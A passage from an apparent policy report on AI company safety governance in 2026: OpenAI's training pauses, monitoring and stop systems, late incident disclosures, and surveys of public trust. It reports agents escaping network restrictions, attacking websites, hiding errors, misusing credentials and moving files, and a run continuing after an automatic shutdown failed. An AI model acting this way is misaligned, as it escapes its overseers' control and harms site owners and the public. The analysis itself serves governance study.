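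The number and variety of signatories show that distrust of Anthropic extends beyond its usual critics, but not that its models are more dangerous than its rivals'. Anthropic's reasoning in February is also its main defence here. A company that thinks self-improving AI is coming anyway may sincerely believe it should be among the first to study it. This defence would be stronger if Anthropic named the evidence that would make it stop regardless of what its rivals did.

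### How companies scored on their 2023 promises

In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. The most systematic check on such promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, in which Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company lets outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. A company got a point on a question if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it did what it had promised.

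The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places. Companies scored worst on securing model weights, the files that would let a thief run a company's model. The average on that measure was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

These scores measure what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. Wang and colleagues used no leaks, news reports or outside analyses, so a company that did something without publishing it got no point. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its model weights. Some of the zeros went to companies that mostly don't build their own models. Apple was scored only five months after signing.

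A high score can mislead as well. One question was whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams, and the evidence for a yes came from the company itself. Decoupling is hard to detect this way, since a company could write the documents that earn points just for show. The study also could not show whether the promises changed anything, because companies may have promised what they were already doing.

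Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which were vague and came with no way to monitor them. They recommend that future commitments define success, and suggest that six months after signing, companies publish a report on what they did about each promise. The White House accord of September 2026 has no enforcement mechanism either.

### What made OpenAI pause

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is better evidence on whether internal rules can restrain a company, because the company stopped valuable work several times. The first pause followed the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says it immediately stopped using its most capable models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then decided job by job what could restart. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI announced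 this on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), though *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) dates the pause to late July.

No published rule seems to have required those two weeks. OpenAI wrote that it "wanted to take the time necessary" to meet its standards, and that it needed an approach that went beyond its Preparedness Framework. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, also without citing a rule.

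OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level of capability, whether or not the company plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model at this level can invent and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then an upcoming model, had reached this level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required.

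This is the best example of a written rule restraining an AI company. OpenAI applied it more strictly than its wording required, acting on suspicion rather than proof. Eleven days later, many Astra jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems. But the rule delayed Astra only briefly. GPT-6 Astra was on the market by 11 September, when *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) described the company's mood, and demand was so heavy that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

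### The September pause

On 20 September a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), an automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

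A month earlier, OpenAI had described a rule for responding when its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary. Staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. If the alert of 20 September belonged to that category, staff missed the deadline by about two hours. OpenAI had evidently written the rule before it had a working shutdown and the staff habits to support it.

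OpenAI's response to the failure was much firmer. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. The public learned of this on 25 September, when the company published its report on the escape. According to the conditions Kahn quotes, the company had to confirm that the gap was closed and carry out more simulated attacks on the system before restarting. It lost work as well as time, because it abandoned the training run that had produced the escape and planned a new one.

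On 28 September, while training was still stopped, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an updated version of the model. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company's own researchers had raised the concerns. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" once OpenAI weighed this against unauthorised behaviour. The delay is a more encouraging sign for employees than a hotline, because the company gave up revenue after their colleagues voiced doubts, but three days later they read that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers.

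| What OpenAI did | What set it off | Rule or choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause in training, late July | The Hugging Face attack | Choice |
| Slower work on Astra from 7 August | Tests that could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability | Rule in the Preparedness Framework |
| Stopping one run on 20 September | An alert from the monitoring system | Probably the 30-minute rule, applied late |
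| Pause in training, 20 September to 1 October | The escape and the failed shutdown | Choice, with stated conditions for restarting |
| Delay of GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | Judgement against an internal standard |

### Who decided, and under what pressure?

The Preparedness Framework leaves most of these decisions to the executives. A Safety Advisory Group made up of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can accept or reject its advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI did not say who decided on the first pause, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee ordered it, approved it or was only told about it. They therefore cannot tell whether executives were free to continue.

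OpenAI was also under heavy outside pressure. The Senate was investigating the attack on Hugging Face. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that the September announcement came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal websites. The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra became public the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Short and Toffel found that companies keep promises to police themselves more often when regulators are watching. These pauses are therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do after an escape that nobody outside the company had heard of.

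OpenAI's training pauses bear on Anthropic's claim that a company gains nothing by stopping alone. OpenAI stopped training twice in three months without any agreement from its rivals, and it remained among the leading companies. But a pause of less than two weeks to repair a known fault sets a company back much less than one that lasts until the company can show that a new kind of model is safe. Altman seems to have thought that the longer kind required other companies to pause too. Siddiqui cites a Bloomberg report that Altman told staff in September he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with other laboratories. The industry's calls for a joint slowdown had already helped bring on an antitrust lawsuit, according to TechSpot.

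Restarting paused work gets less attention than stopping it but needs rules just as much. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that a literature search found no framework with numerical conditions for resuming work. Companies typically promise to wait until the risk has fallen to an "acceptable level" without defining that level. The closest proposal the post describes, by Alaga and Schuett, sets a higher bar for restarting than for stopping, but does not define how good the safeguards must be for each capability. OpenAI's September conditions were more concrete, but OpenAI alone judged whether it had met them.

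### A stop button, and someone to press it

On 18 November OpenAI drew on the lessons of these months in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes how it controls a model from training to release. The fullest outside account is a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A model moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff and then to public release, and each move requires approval from a safety review. If the evidence is insufficient, the company can stop training or withhold the model.

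OpenAI's safeguards change when a model moves from research into use by its staff. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust training alone to prevent harm. It keeps the systems that train its most capable models off the internet, behind several barriers that other AI models continually try to break. Once staff begin using a model for real work, the model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk, and at this stage it relies more on the model behaving well.

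Several of the new controls address the failure of 20 September. A central system called the Control Room can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the machines that run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into an experiment. If the Control Room breaks down, the models' output also stops. A company can test these controls, and they would have shortened the two-and-a-half-hour failure in September.

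However, the 35 seconds start when someone gives the order, so a faster switch does not help if the person on duty hesitates or an executive decides that a promising model should keep running. The document is less strict about decisions than about engineering. It lets the Safety Advisory Group check the decisions made at each stage but does not say when the group must do so. Stelling and colleagues found similar wording throughout the industry's safety policies. The document does let any employee propose that OpenAI make an incident public, and the Advisory Group settles any disagreement.

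OpenAI is also uncertain how demanding the reviews should be. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any major reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to operate, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI described that standard as a goal, and was still working on a framework to make the practice a rule.

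How far the law could enforce these promises depends partly on which document contains them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices meet California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. The Preparedness Framework still sets out the company's own approach, including measures that go beyond what the law requires. SB 53's fines cover the framework a developer publishes under that law. It is less clear that California could fine OpenAI over a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, which contains the rule that slowed work on Astra.

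The Safety and Security Committee could publish each year how many releases it reviewed, how many it delayed, and how often executives rejected the Advisory Group's recommendations. This would settle some of the doubt about who is in charge without revealing any secrets.

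## What leads the public to believe or doubt an AI company?

Hardly anyone outside the industry reads an AI company's safety framework or knows who sits on its safety committee. Most people judge the companies from their own use of chatbots, the news and what others tell them. In recent surveys, most Americans doubted that companies would handle AI responsibly, although about half used chatbots. Most also wanted independent experts to test AI systems, but there is much less evidence on whether this would make them trust the companies more.

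### Trust in the product and trust in its maker

Pollsters who measure "trust in AI" ask about different things. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) asked Americans how much confidence they had in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly", and in the government to regulate AI effectively. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) asked about trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, which covers a bank with a chatbot as well as OpenAI. *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), from the public relations firm Edelman, asked people whom they trusted to tell the truth about generative AI. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Melbourne and KPMG, measured how willing people were to trust AI systems themselves. KPMG, which sells compliance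 advice, helped pay for that survey, but according to the report, the university team worked independently.

| Survey | Who answered, and when | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 8% "a great deal" or "quite a bit", 25% "some", 59% "not too much" or "none" |
| Pew Research Center | The same people | Confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 5%, 20% and 67% for the same answers |
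| Gallup | US adults, 2026 | Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly | 27% "a lot" or "some" |
| Edelman | About 1,000 people in each of five countries, October 2025 | Trust in chief executives to tell the truth about generative AI | US 27%, UK 32%, Germany 33%, Brazil 54%, China 83% |
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | 48,340 people in 47 countries, November 2024 to January 2025 | Willingness to trust AI systems | 46% willing, 35% unwilling |

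People are more confident that AI systems work well than that they are safe. In the Melbourne survey, 65% thought AI systems could give accurate and reliable output, but only 52% thought they were safe, secure and ethically sound.

How much people seem to trust AI companies depends on which answers the researcher counts as trust. In the Melbourne survey, 64% of respondents in advanced economies had at least moderate confidence that big technology companies would develop and use AI in the public's interest. "Moderate" was the middle of a five-point scale, and only 30% had high confidence. Pew's much lower figure of 8% rises to 33% if "some" also counts as confidence.

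Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) reports trust in AI companies as a separate group. Americans who distrusted these companies to use AI responsibly outnumbered those who trusted them by 14 percentage points. The gap was slightly larger for large technology companies, at 18 points, and the federal government also ranked below AI companies.

Pew's figure for companies did not change between August 2024 and February 2026, while the share with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 62% to 67%. Gallup's *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly* (2025), based on a survey of 3,007 adults, reported that trust in businesses rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in May 2025. Gallup's measure then fell to 27%, and among adults under 30 it fell from 30% to 20% in the last year. Pew finished its survey five months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging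 Face, so its figures cannot show how that attack affected trust.

### Who people want to check the companies

In a 2025 Gallup survey, 72% of Americans said independent experts should test AI systems for safety before release, while fewer wanted the government (48%) or each company (37%) to do it (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). A year later, 89% of the 1,690 Americans in Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) supported requiring independent review of the most powerful systems. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and his colleagues, cites similar polling to argue that audits could address public suspicion of "safety-washing", in which companies exaggerate how safe their models are.

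Such broad support is easy to find when respondents aren't told of a downside. Verasight's published answers also include no neutral option, so people without a firm opinion may have been counted as supporters. Gallup did mention a downside when it asked about rules in general. It found that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules.

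*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports an experiment that forced people to trade one aim against another. In December 2025, 14,239 people in seven countries saw pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and chose between them. Each proposal favoured either safety or innovation, put either the government or technology firms in charge, and worked at either the national or the international level. The researchers estimated how much each feature mattered by comparing how often people chose proposals that had it.

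Proposals that favoured safety won 12 percentage points more often than those that favoured innovation. Putting the government in charge rather than companies made a difference of only about three points. Respondents in China, Germany, the UK and the US preferred government authority, those in India and South Africa had no clear preference, and Brazilians leaned slightly towards self-regulation. People therefore seem to care more about what the rules are for than about who runs them. But the experiment measured which rules people like, and they may like a rule without expecting anyone to enforce it. In the United States, 80% of respondents to a Verasight poll wanted the federal government to have the authority to block a risky AI system, but two-thirds of respondents to a Pew poll had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI.

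### Does adding a safeguard raise trust?

The Melbourne researchers asked people whether particular safeguards would make them more willing to trust an AI system. For each safeguard, most said yes. The right to keep one's data out of the system scored highest, at 86%, followed by several others at 84%, including monitoring for accuracy and laws on responsible use. Assurance by an independent third party scored lowest, at 74%.

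The last-place ranking is surprising because so many Americans want independent experts to test AI. One possible reason is that "independent third party" could mean anyone, including a consultant the company picked, while "independent experts" sounds like scientists. People are also poor judges of what would change their minds, and they tend to agree when a question lists only desirable things.

The evidence on certification labels is better, because researchers can show a label to some people and not to others. De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) ran three such experiments with descriptions of AI systems in *Beyond Black Boxes*. A simple "trustworthy AI" label increased people's trust in a system and their intention to use it, mainly by making it seem competent and reliable. A label that also listed the principles behind it worked better. The first experiment had only 128 participants,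 mostly young and living in Germany, and could reliably detect only effects of medium size or larger.

The labels raised trust even though participants could not examine an audit behind them. If a label raises trust even without a serious inspection, a careless company gains as much from it as a careful one. People who saw a labelled system also trusted unlabelled ones less, so a widely used but undemanding label could hurt a small developer that has a safe product but no money for certification. The chemical industry's outside certification made no measurable difference, yet it could have come with such a label.

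Neither the label experiments nor Lundgren and Tallberg's tested whether people trust an AI company more under an outside audit, a legal duty or the company's own promise. A researcher could test this by describing the same company to everyone and randomly varying who vouches for its safety: the company itself, an evaluator whose report the company can veto, an evaluator whose report it cannot veto, or a regulator. If people trusted the two evaluators equally, companies would have little commercial reason to give up the veto.

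The Melbourne survey suggests that many people do not look closely at safeguards. Belief that current rules are adequate correlated strongly with trust in AI (0.67), yet 83% of respondents were not aware of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their own country. Many of those who called the rules adequate were probably expressing general confidence in their institutions or in technology, which could also have raised their trust in AI. New laws might therefore raise trust less than the correlation implies.

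### Distrustful customers

Stated trust only partly predicts behaviour. In the Melbourne survey, the correlation between trusting AI and using it was 0.48, so differences in trust accounted for about 23% of the differences in use. Trust and use probably influence each other, since people who find a tool useful come to trust it.

Use of AI can grow even when trust in it does not. Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, though Pew changed the question slightly. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), which surveyed 3,152 adults in June, also found rising use, while trust in the technology was low and largely unchanged. Among people who avoid chatbots, 60% told Pew that lack of interest was a major reason, 54% cited worry about their personal information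 and 45% doubted the accuracy of the answers.

A person can sensibly use a chatbot to plan a holiday while doubting that its maker would stop a dangerous training run. This weakens Hoffman and Beato's argument that customers will hold AI companies to account. A company can apparently lose much of the public's trust and still gain users, so it needs some other reason to care whether people believe its safety claims.

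### When more disclosure means less trust

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of studies from several countries, found that people tend to trust AI more when they are familiar with it and when someone can explain how it reaches its results. This gives some support to companies, which often assume that openness builds trust. But familiarity does not always increase trust. The share of Americans who told Gallup they knew at least something about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026, while the share who thought it did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. In the 17 countries that the Melbourne team surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share who considered AI systems trustworthy fell from 63% to 56%.

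People's trust depends more on what they learn than on how much they learn. The experiment in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) gave people descriptions of how AI could handle taxes, welfare or bail decisions. Some read only about the benefits, while others also read about a drawback, such as the difficulty of challenging a decision. Trust in government fell when the drawbacks were prominent. A company that publishes only good news may therefore look more trustworthy than one that is honest about its problems.

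People can be right to trust a company less after it discloses a problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outsider thinks there is a 70% chance that a company has its AI agents under control. Each year, a serious incident has a 20% chance of happening at a company with control and an 80% chance at one without it. If the company reports a serious incident, the outsider should lower her estimate to about 37%.

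How much a year without reported incidents should reassure someone depends on the company's reporting habits. If she is 70% confident in a company that always reports its incidents, a quiet year should raise her confidence to about 90%. If the company always hides them, her confidence should stay at 70%. Honest disclosure therefore reduces trust in a company in bad years but lets it earn trust in good ones. However, people who compare an open company with a silent rival may mistake the rival for the safer one, much as a hospital manager might prefer the ward with fewer reported errors.

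### Information that people can assess

In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, O'Neill argued that societies should aim for well-placed trust rather than simply more trust, because some people and institutions do not deserve to be trusted. To place trust well, people need information they can assess, for instance by checking it or questioning whoever supplied it. She warned that transparency may only add to a flood of unsorted information.

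Long technical safety reports are hard for most readers to check. Someone who reads all 37 pages of OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack still can't tell whether it leaves out an important fact. The redactions in METR's October assessment of Anthropic made it hard to check even for specialists.

Detailed reports are still worth writing, because specialists need the details and the public benefits when specialists can argue about them openly. But non-experts can assess simpler things, such as whether the report contains findings that hurt the company, whether an outsider the company could not silence agrees with its findings, and whether the company did what it promised in the previous report. An evaluator could cover these points in two pages and list what the company refused to show it. This summary would be more informative than a label and much easier to use than the full report.

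### OpenAI's late disclosures

In autumn 2026, the public learned of a series of further incidents involving OpenAI's agents, often well after they had happened:

- On 4 September, Reuters reported that the agents had hijacked a German-language wiki. OpenAI had not disclosed this incident and responded only after the report, according to MacDonald (2026), in *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.
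- On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and began using a new internal process for reporting them, as Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, recount. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, describes these as the first reports under a new disclosure framework. The models had hidden errors, misused credentials and moved files online during training and testing, according to Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*.
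- Later in September came news of incidents involving an Australian Medicare site and US government websites.
- On 16 October, OpenAI disclosed four more, which involved financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them critical but had not discovered or disclosed them until months later, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

The new framework appeared 12 days after Reuters exposed an incident that OpenAI had not disclosed. Koch and his co-authors, who support whistleblowers, say the company concealed at least one incident for weeks until outside investigators found it, and refused to answer members of Congress who asked about others. They quote Altman's reply about the delays: "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

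Research on trust repair helps explain what such a reply can achieve. Kim, Ferrin, Cooper and Dirks (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, asked people to judge a job applicant after watching a recorded interview. The applicant, an accountant, had been accused of filing an incorrect tax return in an earlier job. Some participants heard that she had not known the tax rules well enough, and others that she had broken them on purpose to please a client. She either apologised or denied responsibility.

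An apology restored more trust than a denial when the accusation concerned competence, but a denial restored more when it concerned integrity. The researchers think this is because people accept that a competent accountant can make a mistake, so an apology with a promise to improve reassures them. But people believe an honest accountant would never cheat, so admitting one dishonest act counts heavily against her. In a second experiment, participants also learned whether the accusation was true. When the evidence showed guilt, an earlier apology worked better than an earlier denial.

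In his reply, Altman treats the delays as slowness, which is a failure of competence. That explanation is plausible for incidents OpenAI had not noticed. Parekh (2026), in *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood*, relays an Axios report from late September that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour by their models. Finding a serious one among so many takes time. Denying that there were other incidents would also have been risky for OpenAI, since its own logs might have proved it wrong.

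If the company knew about an incident and chose not to mention it, it failed to act with integrity, and an apology for being slow misdescribes that failure. The phrase "discover or disclose" could mean either this or that the company found out late. To tell which, outsiders need the dates for each incident: when it happened, when the monitors or staff noticed it, when an executive learned of it, and when OpenAI told those affected and then the public. A long gap before discovery would point to poor monitoring, and a long gap afterwards would point to concealment, unless the company needed the time to fix a security flaw. The EU's reporting deadlines start when a company learns that its model was involved, so a company that monitors badly can report an incident long after it happened and still meet the deadline.

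The accountant experiments measured which replies restore trust, but not whether that trust is deserved. A guilty company may win back more trust with a convincing denial than with a confession, as long as nobody finds evidence of its guilt. This gives the public a reason to value outside investigators and employees who can contradict the company's account.

### Why insiders' warnings travel further

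In September 2026, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after four months, gave up his equity and wrote publicly that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone within the decade. His statement had an effect that few safety reports have had. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that several current Anthropic employees agreed with him, and that dozens of members of Congress then called for urgent action.

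Whether the public believes a claim about AI depends partly on who makes it. In Edelman's survey, 53% of Americans trusted scientists or AI researchers to tell the truth about generative AI, about twice the share who trusted chief executives. Coxon's warning also cost him his shares, which suggests that he meant it, whereas any company can offer an assurance.

Sincerity does not make a forecast accurate. Coxon's claim about what AI developers believe was fairly easy to support, since colleagues could confirm their own beliefs. Their agreement is weaker evidence that those beliefs are right, because people who work at the same company and read the same research are not independent witnesses. One senior Democrat in Congress told Solender, "I think he's wrong," and said that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their credibility.

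A vivid warning can also spread faster than anyone can check it. Edelman found that Americans trusted friends and family (71%) and "someone like me" (68%) more than researchers, though most of these people have no way to test a claim about an unreleased model. Lundgren and Tallberg note that striking events have strongly affected public views on regulating nuclear power, and they expect the same for AI. A frightening prediction could lead to a useful law, or to a hasty one aimed at the wrong danger. If the prediction doesn't come true on time, people may listen less to the next employee with a well-documented complaint.

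Listeners can protect themselves by separating what an insider saw from what the insider predicts. If an engineer says that her company cut a model's testing from six weeks to one, an evaluator with access to the records can check. A forecast of extinction can't be checked against records in the same way, but the forecaster can say which observations led to it, and others can check those.
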